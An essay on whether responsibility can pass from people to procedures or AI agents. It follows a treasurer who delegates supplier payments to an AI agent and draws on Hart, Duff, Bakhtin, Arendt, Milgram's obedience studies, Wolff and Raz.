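# Trust, human confirmation and responsibility in autonomous systems

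## Trust, confirmation and responsibility: the terms and the claims

When people automate a task, they also hand over many of the small decisions within it. According to one thesis, automation cannot fully replace trust, because responsibility stays with the person who acts, delegates or approves. Trust here means relying on someone who can let others down and can answer to them for it. People do not rely on a machine such as a lift in this way. The thesis draws on moral philosophy, law and studies of people who supervise machines. It has become more important in practice as companies deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, often many in a row, towards a goal that someone gave them.

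Suppose a company treasurer approves every supplier payment by hand, checking the bank account on each invoice against the one on file. As the company grows, she starts approving batches of two hundred payments with one signature. Then she hands the job to an AI agent, which matches invoices with orders and pays about 4,000 of them a month. It consults her on a dozen, either because the sum is above €100,000 or because the invoice matches no order. (These figures are illustrative.) One morning, an email that appears to come from a regular supplier gives new bank details. The agent updates the record and sends €60,000 to a stranger without asking her. Who is responsible for the loss?

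### What "responsible" can mean

Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joel Feinberg with showing in the 1960s how often writers on responsibility misunderstood one another, and sometimes confused themselves, about which sense of the word they meant. Feinberg found ten or eleven senses and Hart found four or five, and analysing the treasurer's case requires five.

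Causing the harm is the weakest kind of responsibility. The fraudster caused the loss, and so did the agent that sent the money, the treasurer who switched the agent on, and perhaps a colleague who left the supplier list in a shared folder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He clearly caused it, but whether he is to blame is a separate question.

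The treasurer's job also gives her a duty to look after the company's cash. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists this kind, role-responsibility, among Hart's senses of responsibility, along with causal responsibility, liability and the mental capacity to be responsible. Her duty existed before the fraudster wrote his email, and whether she fulfills it does not depend on whether any money is lost.

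Answerability is the sense of responsibility that matters most for what follows. A person is answerable for an act when others can rightly ask her to justify it and to respond to criticism of it. Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), starts from a driver who has damaged a parked car. The owner should not blame him straight away, but she can expect an explanation and criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. He might justify what he did by saying that he swerved to avoid a small boy, or excuse it by saying that his steering failed although he had looked after the car. In both cases he admits that he did it. He does not admit this if he says "Jones was driving" or "I was unconscious, from a fit that nobody could have foreseen".

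So a driver can be answerable and still be blameless once he has answered. Duff adds that moral answerability is typically strict, meaning that people must answer even for harms they caused accidentally and without fault. If that is right, the board can put its question to the treasurer before anyone knows whether she did anything wrong. It is still unclear whether the payment was something she did. It plainly was when she released it by hand, but when the agent released it, she might reply "the agent paid it", as a driver might reply "Jones was driving". Whether she must answer for the payment depends largely on whether that reply is legitimate.

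It is unclear whether the agent could answer in her place. Gardner describes basic responsibility as the ability to explain oneself as a rational being, by offering a justification or an excuse, even a bad one. Citing a cause is not enough. If A hits B, and B falls and knocks C over, B has no reasons to give for knocking C over and "might as well have been a fridge". The agent's log of the €60,000 payment likewise gives only causes. A language model can also produce a paragraph that reads like an excuse. Whether this could ever count as answering depends on whether anything other than a human being can be morally responsible, and opinions differ on that, according to the 2023 revision of the same Stanford Encyclopedia entry.

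Accountability here means an institutional arrangement in which someone must explain an act to others who can impose consequences. The treasurer reports to an audit committee, which can dismiss her. Such an arrangement can hold the wrong person to account. Someone can also be clearly answerable without being accountable in this sense, as when the sole owner of a small firm loses money that a friend lent him and nobody audits him. Some philosophers use the word for something closer to blame. Gary Watson, for example, uses it for the demands that people make on one another and their adverse response when someone fails to meet them.

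Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Duff's example is the offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit without knowing it or having any reasonable way to know. He thinks such convictions are unjust, and he uses "liability" more broadly to include openness to moral blame. In the treasurer's case, the company will probably have to pay the supplier a second time, however careful everybody was, because money sent to a stranger does not settle the debt.

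### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for being morally responsible, in the sense of being open to praise or blame. The person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have known enough about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually take each condition to be necessary and the two together to be sufficient. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds the pair at the core of Hart's work and traces it back at least to Aristotle. Duff illustrates both conditions with a guest who breaks a Ming vase. If a running child knocked him into it, he lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind the door he was opening, he didn't know it was there and could not have been expected to know.

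The Stanford entry lists up to four things a person may need to know: what one is doing, what makes it right or wrong, what may come of it, and what one could do instead. The treasurer who approves payments by hand is well placed to know all four. She sees one payee, one amount and one account number, and she can refuse. A good forgery may still fool her, even if she is careful. But approving by hand gives her a fair chance to discover the fraud, so it is reasonable to ask her why she missed it.

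When she approves payments in batches, both conditions apply to the batch as a whole rather than to each payment. She can reject the batch, but that would delay two hundred payments because of one doubtful one, so she will be reluctant to do it. Her understanding of what she is doing also changes, from "sending €60,000 to this account" to "paying the April invoices", with the stranger's account listed somewhere on the fourth page.

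Once the agent is running, it can act on the email and make the transfer without any action by the treasurer, who confirms about 0.3 per cent of the payments. She exercises control earlier and more generally, by deciding which accounts the agent can draw on, what its limit is, when it has to ask, and whether it runs at all. She knows in advance that an agent paying thousands of invoices will sometimes pay the wrong account, but not when, or whose. Philosophers disagree about whether such knowledge is specific enough for blame. Some, including Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas, hold that a person is to blame for a consequence only if she believed that an event of that very kind could result. Others, including John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, accept a vaguer belief, such as that somebody might come to harm. On the strict view, the treasurer is not to blame unless she had thought of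 false bank details, whereas on the looser view she met this part of the knowledge condition when she switched the agent on.

The treasurer may also be responsible because of how she set up the system. Most philosophers think that ignorance does not excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. In the Stanford entry's example, John presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John had thrown away, unread, the booklet that the fitness centre gave him when it hired him, he is at fault for doing so, and his blame for the broken arm traces back to that. The treasurer may be at fault in the same way if she skipped the supplier's warning about changed bank details, or raised the limit from €20,000 because the questions annoyed her.

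Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue, however, that blame for the earlier act requires the same awareness as blame for any other. If the treasurer set the limit in good faith, blame has to be traced back another step, and there may be nobody to blame. Most philosophers find this far too lenient, although they disagree about where the argument fails. Alexander Guerrero holds that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead with it. William FitzPatrick goes further and blames people for ignorance that comes from laziness or overconfidence, even if they saw nothing wrong in what they were doing. The disagreement matters a great deal for a system that runs for months after its set-up, because the treasurer may make no further decisions about most of the payments.

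Other people also have only partial control. One firm trained the model, another wrote the matching rules, and somebody in the IT department connected the mailbox. Philosophers of technology call this the problem of many hands. Their standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the accidents and found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for answering.

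### From operator to observer

Here, a system's autonomy means how much it does between one human decision and the next. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides autonomy into five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The last column applies these levels to the treasurer.

| Level | User's role | What the user can still do | The treasurer's version |
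|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the work and direct every action; the agent helps on request | She pays each invoice; the agent points out an account number that has changed |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan, share out tasks, take over the agent's work at any time | They split the invoices, and she takes back any that worry her |
| 3 | Consultant | Give preferences and feedback, ask for changes; perhaps no direct takeover | The agent plans the payment run and asks which suppliers can wait |
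| 4 | Approver | Supply passwords, clear obstacles, sign off consequential actions | The agent pays, and brings her the dozen exceptions |
| 5 | Observer | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | She reads a list of payments already made |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. An agent that has to consult its user before each action has low autonomy however capable it is, and a mediocre agent that runs unattended on a narrow task has a lot. The treasurer's agent stopped asking about sums under €100,000 because someone set that limit, not because it had become good at paying them.

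Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces graduated levels of automation to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. Current rival scales can use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers a scale whose labels describe the machine's role. Its "consultant" is the AI at level 2, while Feng and colleagues use the word for the user at level 3. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ranks agents by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for them. At its middle level, an action needs human approval unless it is reversible or safeguards are in place. A change to a code repository counts as reversible, but a command to an industrial chemical process does not, and a payment to a fraudster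 is probably closer to the second case.

Products similar to the treasurer's arrangement are already on the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places 30 widely used agents on the five-level scale, based on public documentation rather than product testing. On the platforms that companies use to build their own agents, people configure the agent closely and then often let it run at levels 3 to 5. On six of these platforms, an event such as a new email can start the agent with no human involved in the task itself. Some browser agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it.

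A scale of roles doesn't show how often an agent asks for approval. The treasurer is an approver whether the agent asks about every tenth payment or every thousandth. She was arguably an approver already when she signed batches in ordinary payment software. At level 5, the agent stops asking and she becomes an observer. A confirmation is a human act that lets a proposed action go ahead and could have stopped it. An observer can switch the agent off, but she never confirms a payment because none waits for her approval.

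### The two claims

The thesis about trust rests on two claims, one about where responsibility can go and one about what a confirmation is worth.

The transfer question is whether responsibility for an act can pass from the person who performs, delegates or approves it to the procedure she followed, so that she no longer has to answer for it. Responsibility here means answerability. People can easily transfer liability, for example to an insurer that takes on the duty to pay in return for a premium, and they transfer tasks whenever they delegate. A procedure, such as the company's payment policy, is a fixed set of rules for reaching a decision, whether followed by people, software or both. Suppose the treasurer tells the board that the policy let the agent pay anything under €100,000 and that she followed it. If she means this as her justification, she is answering for the payment. If she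 means that the board should look elsewhere for an answer, she is claiming a transfer, and according to the thesis, no such transfer ever happens.

According to the rarity argument, the fewer confirmations a system asks for in doing a given amount of work, the more each one is worth. The simplest measure of a confirmation's worth is the loss it can be expected to prevent. When the treasurer clicked 4,000 times a month, each click protected one payment. Now she clicks twelve times, but the smaller number alone does not make each click protect more payments. Her answer on Tuesday about a €150,000 invoice did nothing to protect the €60,000 that left on Wednesday. Anyone making the argument has to show that the remaining questions are asked where they prevent the most loss, or that her answers also protect payments she is not asked about.

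The transfer question is about who is accountable, so counting intercepted frauds can't settle it. The rarity argument depends on what the agent asks and how carefully the treasurer checks before she clicks, both of which can be measured.

Suppose that responsibility never transfers, and that the treasurer approves whatever the agent shows her because she is out of practice and short of context. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem for approvers. She is then responsible for every payment, but her twelve confirmations prevent nothing, so the first claim holds and the second fails. Now suppose that responsibility does transfer, and that following the policy relieves her of it completely. The agent's rare questions might still pick out the dozen payments most likely to be fraudulent, and her careful answers might save the company a large sum each year. Each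 confirmation would then be worth far more than one was in the days of paper invoices, even though she would not be responsible for any of them.

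## Following orders and rules as an excuse (from 1919)

If the treasurer tells the board to look to the payment policy for an answer, she is using a defence that philosophers and judges examined long before anyone automated a payment. The Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin attacked the idea behind it in an unfinished treatise, written between about 1919 and 1921 and first published in 1986. He argued that a person has a "non-alibi in Being", as the English edition, *Toward a Philosophy of the Act* (1993), puts it.

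Bakhtin holds that nobody has an alibi for their own acts, because each person occupies a unique place and moment, and nobody else can do what that person can do from there. Rules, by contrast, apply to anybody. A rule that companies should pay approved suppliers within thirty days may be excellent, but someone still has to decide that it covers a particular invoice on a particular day, and then send the money.

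Bakhtin compares that step to signing a document. An obligation, however correct its content, binds a person only when he acknowledges it as his own. An official who represents a state or a church remains personally answerable, because accepting the role was his own act. Bakhtin calls people who treat their whole lives as representation "pretenders". So the policy the treasurer points to does not excuse her, because she signed it.

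If only a signature binds, someone who never signs would seem to be free. Bakhtin can reply that refusing to sign is also something a person does from his own place in the world. That makes the person answerable for refusing, but it is less clear that it binds him to the obligation. Bakhtin's view may also rest on a religious premise. Borisova (2023), in *Изначальный поступок* ("The Original Act"), argues that the life and death of Christ determine the world as Bakhtin's moral philosophy conceives it. A secular reader can still accept that rules need someone to apply them, but will want another account of why anyone should sign. The signature metaphor also doesn't settle how much choice a person must have had, which the courts had to decide after the Second World War.

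### Nuremberg and the moral choice

Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946, a superior's order did not free a defendant from responsibility, although the judges could reduce his sentence because of it. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, restated the tribunal's law as a set of principles. According to Principle IV, as given in the United Nations' *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, someone who acts on the order of his government or a superior is still responsible under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

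The proviso makes the excuse depend on the situation of the person who received the order, so the order alone is not enough. The wording doesn't specify how terrible the alternative has to be before a choice stops being possible, though the excuse of anyone who obeyed under threat may depend on it.

"Responsibility" in Principle IV means liability to punishment. A defendant who had no moral choice escapes punishment by explaining to a court what he did and what would have happened to him if he had refused. In Duff's terms, he is offering an excuse, and so admits that the act was his. Principle IV therefore does not support the idea that the order relieves him of having to answer for the act, even when he escapes punishment.

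### The cog and the court

Adolf Eichmann, the SS official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, stood trial in Jerusalem in 1961. Part of his defence was that he had been a small cog in a large machine. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had fled Germany in 1933, reported on the trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963). Her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, which the Montréal Review republished in 2023, examines his defence.

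Arendt accepts part of the excuse that a person was only a cog in the system. She thinks one has to treat an administration's staff as cogs to describe how it works, because a working bureaucracy must be able to replace any of them. From that point of view, it is even true that somebody else would have done the job. She even says that everyone in the public life of the Third Reich except Hitler was a cog. But a court tries a person, and when a defendant answers "Not I but the system did it", the court asks why he became a cog or remained one.

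The plea resembles "Jones was driving", except that there is no other person to blame. Arendt observes that a defendant who wants to shift responsibility has to name other people, who then become possible codefendants. The system can still be a mitigating circumstance, as poverty is when a court tries someone for a crime committed in a slum.

Arendt also objects to the word "obedience". A child obeys, and becomes helpless if he refuses to cooperate, but when adults refuse, their leader becomes helpless. An adult who claims to have obeyed has therefore supported the enterprise, and the right question for Eichmann is "Why did you support?" This is convincing for an official who could have asked for a transfer, but much less so for people whom a regime can compel. Arendt makes some allowance for them. She exempts slaves along with children, and she accepts complete powerlessness as an excuse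 from political responsibility, which is responsibility for the state of the world rather than for one's own deeds.

The same essay calls bureaucracy "the rule of nobody" and, for that reason, perhaps the cruellest form of rule. Arendt developed the thought in *On Violence* (1970). First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody* quotes that book on fully developed bureaucracy, in which people have nobody to argue with or bring their grievances to, and cannot locate responsibility.

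This seems to contradict what she says about the courtroom, where judges do locate responsibility. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* finds a similar tension in her thought, between condemning the perpetrators and explaining them. Both claims can be true if they are about different things. If a supplier calls about a missing payment and four departments each refer him to another, he has found nobody who will answer for it, but that doesn't mean nobody made the decision. A court with the files and the power to summon witnesses might identify the person in an afternoon. On this reading, rule by nobody is a failure to hold people to account for decisions they are still answerable for.

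### The argument against transfer

Bakhtin and Arendt supply most of the material for a general argument:

1. Following a procedure is itself an act of the person who follows it.
2. Whoever acts with control over the act, and with knowledge of what it involves, is answerable for it.
3. A procedure cannot answer for anything.
4. So when someone follows a procedure with control and knowledge, answerability for the act stays with that person and cannot pass to the procedure.

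The first two premises establish that the person who follows the procedure is answerable, and the third establishes that the procedure cannot be answerable instead. The conclusion is consistent with other people also being answerable, such as whoever wrote the rules.

**Is following a procedure always an act?** Following a routine out of habit is still an act, even if years of practice mean the person hardly decides anything while doing it. A treasurer who signs her fortieth batch while thinking about something else could put the pen down, unlike the driver who has an unforeseeable fit. It is harder to say whether she must answer for paying the April invoices or for sending €60,000 to a stranger. That depends on what she knew, which the second premise covers. Once the agent is running, the argument applies directly only to her earlier acts of adopting the policy and switching the agent on.

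Some people under orders cannot leave. Arendt quotes the jurist A. V. Dicey on the soldier who may be shot by a court martial if he disobeys and hanged by a judge and jury if he obeys. She adopts the writer Mary McCarthy's remark that a man who points a gun at you and tells you to kill your friend "is tempting you, that is all". Arendt concludes that a threat to one's life may be a legal excuse for a crime but never a moral justification.

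One can think this too harsh and still accept the premise. A payments clerk whose right to stay in the country depends on his job has far less freedom than the treasurer to hold up a suspicious transfer. If he lets it through and says "I would have been deported", most people would blame him little or not at all. He was still the person who had to answer for letting it through, and he has done so by giving his reason. Blame shrinks as a person's control shrinks, but he stops being answerable only when he has not acted at all, as when someone else physically forces his hand onto the key.

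People who stayed when they could have left sometimes say they did so to prevent something worse. This answer is a justification that others can assess, and Arendt is critical of it. She writes that those who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. She adds that in Germany people accepted each anti-Jewish measure on the ground that refusing to cooperate would make matters worse, until nothing worse was possible.

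People who cannot see the outcome weaken the argument more. Suppose a clerk copies names onto a list and has no way to find out what the list is for. He controls the copying and knows he is doing it, so he is responsible for it. But if the list is used to arrest people, he lacked the knowledge that would make him responsible for the arrests. The premise still holds, because it concerns only what people know, but the conclusion covers less. If a hundred people are each responsible for their own small part, their combined responsibility may fall well short of the harm, which is one form of the problem of many hands. Arendt's question of why he went on working in such a place helps only if the clerk had some reason to wonder about the place.

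A person may also see the outcome but not see that it is wrong. Under the law of superior orders, soldiers are expected to disobey orders that are "manifestly unlawful", and an Israeli military court wrote that the unlawfulness of such an order should fly above it like a black flag. Arendt points out that this works only where criminal orders are the exception. Under Hitler they were the rule, and the orders that seemed manifestly unlawful to Eichmann were Himmler's in autumn 1944 to stop the deportations. Philosophers such as Zimmerman and Rosen, who hold that blame requires awareness of wrongdoing, would have trouble blaming him.

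Arendt does blame people like him, because a few others in the same society refused to take part. In her account, these few had no better rules than their neighbours, but they asked themselves whether they could live with themselves after taking part. Their example is good evidence that judging for oneself was possible, but it doesn't prove that everybody could have done it.

**Could a procedure answer after all?** It is hard to imagine a printed rulebook answering its critics. It may open with a page of reasons, but those reasons, and any reply, come from its authors. The people behind the rules provide a better challenge. Joseph Raz argued that people sometimes do better by following an authority than by acting on their own judgement. If he is right, a follower may have an excellent justification for obeying, which still counts as an answer.

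A superior who says "I take responsibility" makes himself answerable, but whether he also releases his subordinate depends on who is entitled to an answer from her. The board could waive its own claim by promising the treasurer never to question her about payments under €100,000, but it could not waive the claim of a supplier she had defrauded. Such a waiver is the closest thing to a transfer of responsibility that the argument has to allow, but it only gives up the claims of the people who make it, and it doesn't make the policy answerable for anything.

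### Milgram's volunteers

People who follow instructions often feel that they are no longer responsible for what they do. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram began at Yale University in the early 1960s. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and engineers, for what he told them was a study of memory. He paid each of them $4.50, which they could keep whatever happened.

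Each man drew lots with an accountant posing as another volunteer, and the draw was rigged so that the real volunteer always became the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The teacher watched the learner being strapped into a chair next door. He then read out word pairs, and each time the learner made a mistake, he had to press the next of thirty switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The machine gave the learner no shocks, but every teacher had felt a real 45-volt shock beforehand. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer.

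If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four scripted replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

Of the 40 men, 26 went to the end, at 450 volts, though fourteen psychology students asked to predict the result had expected about 1 per cent to do so. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, five men refused to go beyond that level, and nine more dropped out between 315 and 375. Many sweated, trembled and dug their nails into their flesh, including men who carried on to the end.

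In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram (1974) reports that a typical participant, when asked why he had gone on, said "I was just doing what I was told". Milgram thought such men were sincere. In his account they had entered an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes and no longer as responsible for what he does. His moral concern shifts to how well he is doing the job. Milgram also noticed that the sentence "The experiment requires that you continue" worked well on people, who heard a demand that seemed to come from no human being and did not ask whose experiment it was.

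In one variation of Milgram's obedience experiment, the volunteer only read out the word test while a second person pressed the switches that gave the shocks. Of 40 volunteers, 37 stayed to the end, and afterwards they said that the man at the switch was responsible. Dividing the work this way gives both people an excuse, because the man at the switch can say that he was under orders. Milgram wrote that the person who takes full responsibility for the act "has evaporated".

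Milgram's own figures fit this account only partly. After the sessions he asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. According to the summary in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), those who had defied the experimenter saw themselves as mainly responsible, while those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves. If the obedient participants had thought of themselves as mere instruments, they should have given him nearly all of it. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, reply that people who believe they have just given a man a 450-volt shock may well blame themselves afterwards, whatever they felt while doing it.

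Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that the participants were "engaged followers" who continued because they believed in the science and saw the experimenter as its representative. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, point out that only the last of the experimenter's four set replies is a clear order, and that participants almost always refused when they heard it. They had already resisted the other three by then, but the order also worked worst in a later study that gave different people different replies. Obedience also ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across Milgram's variations, which would be surprising if authority simply stopped people from using their judgement.

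The team restaged five of the variations with 14 professional actors, who played characters they had developed and did not know what the study would involve. The more a character identified with the experimenter relative to the learner, the further he or she tended to go. This is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and everyone in it was acting.

Grzyb and Dolinski have several objections. The fourth reply broke a promise that participants could leave at any time, which might explain the refusals without any theory of identification. In one famous version of the experiment, expert judges rated identification with the learner as stronger than identification with the experimenter, yet most participants obeyed. When researchers presented the memory test as commercial market research, people obeyed just as much as they did for science.

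Another explanation is embarrassment. About 55 per cent of people went to the end in variations where stopping meant confronting the experimenter face to face, compared with about 11 per cent in variations where it did not. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023), in which volunteers were told to kill insects, reported results that are hard to reconcile with an agentic state. But in the recordings, most of those who obeyed seemed to feel obliged to, and did not look like happy believers in the cause. Probably no single mechanism explains all these findings.

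### Feeling relieved and being relieved

The rival readings make only a limited difference to whether responsibility transferred to the experimenter. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the volunteers shared the experimenter's aim and chose to serve it, which is close to what Arendt meant by support. If Milgram is right, they sincerely felt that the experimenter was responsible, but they could have been mistaken.

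The men's responsibility depends on what they could do and what they knew. They could stop without losing their money or suffering any penalty, and 14 men in the same position did. They heard the pounding, and most rated the last shocks as extremely painful. The experimenter's assurance that there would be no permanent damage partly excuses them, but pressing the switch was still their own act.

Letting feelings decide who is responsible would also give an absurd result. The men who stopped would bear more responsibility than those who gave every shock up to 450 volts, because only the men who stopped saw themselves as mainly responsible. People can also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. Arendt recalls that in postwar Germany people who had done nothing told one another how guilty they felt, while very few of the criminals showed any remorse.

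The agentic state would relieve people of responsibility if it took away their control, as a seizure does. The volunteers' behaviour suggests that it did not. They argued, stalled and asked to stop, and when the experimenter told them they had no choice, some replied that they did. Many obeyed under great strain, but such strain suggests that they knew they had a decision to make.

Experimenters can quite easily make people feel that they aren't responsible for what they do under orders, whether or not that is true. Milgram's experimenter told any volunteer who asked that he, the experimenter, was responsible for harm to the learner. He could accept responsibility himself, but he couldn't release the volunteer from the learner's claim, which only the learner could waive.

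Feeling responsible affects what people do. When the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the procedure up to 150 volts, *The Psychologist* reports, the participants who expressed a sense of responsibility for their actions were the least likely to go further. This is only a correlation, and people who meant to stop anyway may have been more willing to talk about responsibility. The insect experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied how strongly they stressed that the decision was the volunteer's own, and stressing it reduced obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski similarly had some volunteers teach the learner before testing him, hoping they would feel partly responsible for his mistakes. Nine of these 40 volunteers refused before the end of a shortened, ten-switch version, compared with four of the 40 who only tested him. The difference is too small to rule out chance, although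 the volunteers who had taught the learner needed more frequent urging to continue.

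## Handing judgement to an authority or an organisation (from 1970)

The treasurer could accept that following the payment policy was her own act and still say that part of her responsibility has passed to the policy or to whoever set it. Bakhtin and Arendt were mainly concerned with people who hide behind a role or who should have refused an order. But most deference is harmless and much of it is wise, as when patients take the tablets their doctors prescribe or bookkeepers use tax tables they have never checked. If responsibility can pass to an authority or a procedure at all, the transfer should be easiest to see in cases like these.

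The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970) argued that people who defer to others give up their autonomy but remain responsible for what they do. His book *In Defense of Anarchism* distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. A person is responsible for what he does because he can choose how to act. Taking responsibility means gathering facts, predicting outcomes, examining his motives and criticising his principles. Wolff calls someone who does this and acts on his own conclusions autonomous, which is a different idea from the autonomy of a machine. People can give up this autonomy whenever they like, by doing what someone else says without asking whether it is good or wise. They are still responsible because they can still choose, and Wolff applies this even to slaves.

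Wolff defines obedience as doing what someone says because they say it. A passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders only because confusion would lead to deaths isn't obeying in this sense, since he would follow another passenger if the crowd had started doing so. A patient who leaves decisions about her treatment to her doctor does give up her autonomy, but only over her health. Wolff thinks this can be reasonable, and even wonders whether it is ever reasonable not to do so in a world of technical expertise. Yet he also calls autonomy a person's primary obligation, and expects citizens to learn enough science to follow debates about nuclear policy. He says that people must be autonomous "wherever and whenever possible", but this gives little guidance to someone handling 4,000 invoices a month.

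Wolff also discusses people who say they will take responsibility for the consequences of an act they haven't thought about. He considers this better than refusing responsibility, but they still have a duty to think about the act. If the treasurer tells the board that she takes full responsibility for whatever the agent pays, she has acknowledged that duty but still has to carry it out.

Wolff accepts that a person can sometimes be bound by another's decision without losing autonomy. If the members of a community unanimously adopt principles of arbitration, a member who later loses a case must accept the arbitration board's ruling, because the principles came from his own will. Someone who gives a proxy exact voting instructions is bound by the result as if he had been there. Wolff is much more doubtful about an elected representative who votes on matters nobody had raised at the election.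 Older payment software, which pays when an invoice matches an order, resembles the proxy, while an AI agent that works out for itself what to do about an email is closer to the representative.

### Raz and the arbitrator

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the best case for handing over judgement. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he considers two people who refer a dispute to an arbitrator and agree to abide by the decision. Suppose a buyer wants a discount because the goods arrived late. The arbitrator considers the contract, the delay and its cost, and rules that the buyer must pay in full. The ruling gives the buyer a new reason to pay, which "is not just another reason to be added to the others" (Raz, quoted in Himma, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*). It replaces the reasons that the arbitrator has already weighed. If the buyer counted the delay again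 and refused to pay, there would have been no point in asking the arbitrator. Raz calls this the pre-emption thesis.

Raz's normal justification thesis is a test for when such deference is warranted. Roughly, someone has legitimate authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by trying to follow the authority's directives than by relying on her own judgement. Raz calls his theory the service conception because authorities, on this view, serve the people they direct. *The Service Conception* lists the thesis as one of three conditions. Another, in Raz's later work, is that getting the right result must matter more than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse would fail this condition, while checking a bank account number would probably meet it.

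Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the treasurer wrongly pays eight invoices in a thousand when judging alone, and that a strict policy of telephoning the supplier about every new account number cuts this to three. She may be tempted to skip the call whenever an email looks genuine. Unless she can tell which calls she can safely skip, she will bring back some of the errors the policy prevents, so she does better to follow it even when she disagrees. She can still think about the merits, because Raz's account restricts only what she acts on.

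She also doesn't have to follow the policy blindly. According to Raz, the parties may disregard an arbitrator's decision if he was drunk or took a bribe, or if important new evidence turns up. Raz also distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the mistake is small but anyone can see it. Another total may be wrong by thousands, which is a great mistake, but nobody will notice without redoing the sum. Raz leaves open whether a clearly wrong directive still binds. But he points out that people could make an exception for clear mistakes without losing the benefit of authority, because they can notice such mistakes without repeating the authority's work. To make an exception for great mistakes, they would have to repeat that work every time.

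The strongest argument that some responsibility transfers is that the duty to defend the ruling on its merits passes from the buyer to the arbitrator. If the buyer was right not to weigh the delay again, it makes little sense to demand that he justify the payment by discussing the delay. He can properly reply that the arbitrator dealt with that question, and his critic should then ask the arbitrator.

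The buyer still has to answer for paying. To justify relying on this arbitrator, he has to show that the arbitrator judged such disputes better than he would have, that this dispute was within the arbitrator's remit, and that there was no sign of a bribe or an obvious mistake. These questions are fewer and more general than those he would face if he had to defend the merits of each decision. If the treasurer relies on a written policy, whoever wrote it has to defend its merits.

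With the agent, the exception for clear mistakes may be useless in practice. The arbitrator's ruling takes effect only when the buyer sends the money, which gives him a chance to notice an obvious mistake. The €60,000 payment might have looked obviously wrong to anyone who compared the new account with the old one, but nobody had to check it before it went out.

Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, presents Raz's theory as a response to Wolff's. For Wolff, a person who follows directives without judging their merits has forfeited her autonomy, however good the directives are. A follower of Raz can reply that she used her own judgement when she concluded that she would do better by deferring. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) argues that Raz's conception is incompatible with any plausible account of autonomy or rationality. Himma rejects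 the normal justification thesis, and the gist of his complaint, as his article's title indicates, is that being smarter than someone doesn't confer a right to give her orders. This is a serious problem for a theory of government but a much smaller one for the treasurer, who needs only a good reason to follow the policy, whether or not those who wrote it had a right to her obedience.

In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises Raz's theory on the basis of its requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. This difficulty affects the treasurer more. She can find out whether the policy is better than her own judgement only if someone counts the errors of both. Some errors, such as small overpayments that a supplier quietly keeps, never come to light, and without a fair count she is relying on the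 policy's reputation.

### Many hands

The parties to a dispute can ask a single arbitrator for his reasons, but a decision by a large organisation may have dozens of contributors, none of whom made it alone. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which is about governments. Thompson thinks the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and whether she acted willingly.

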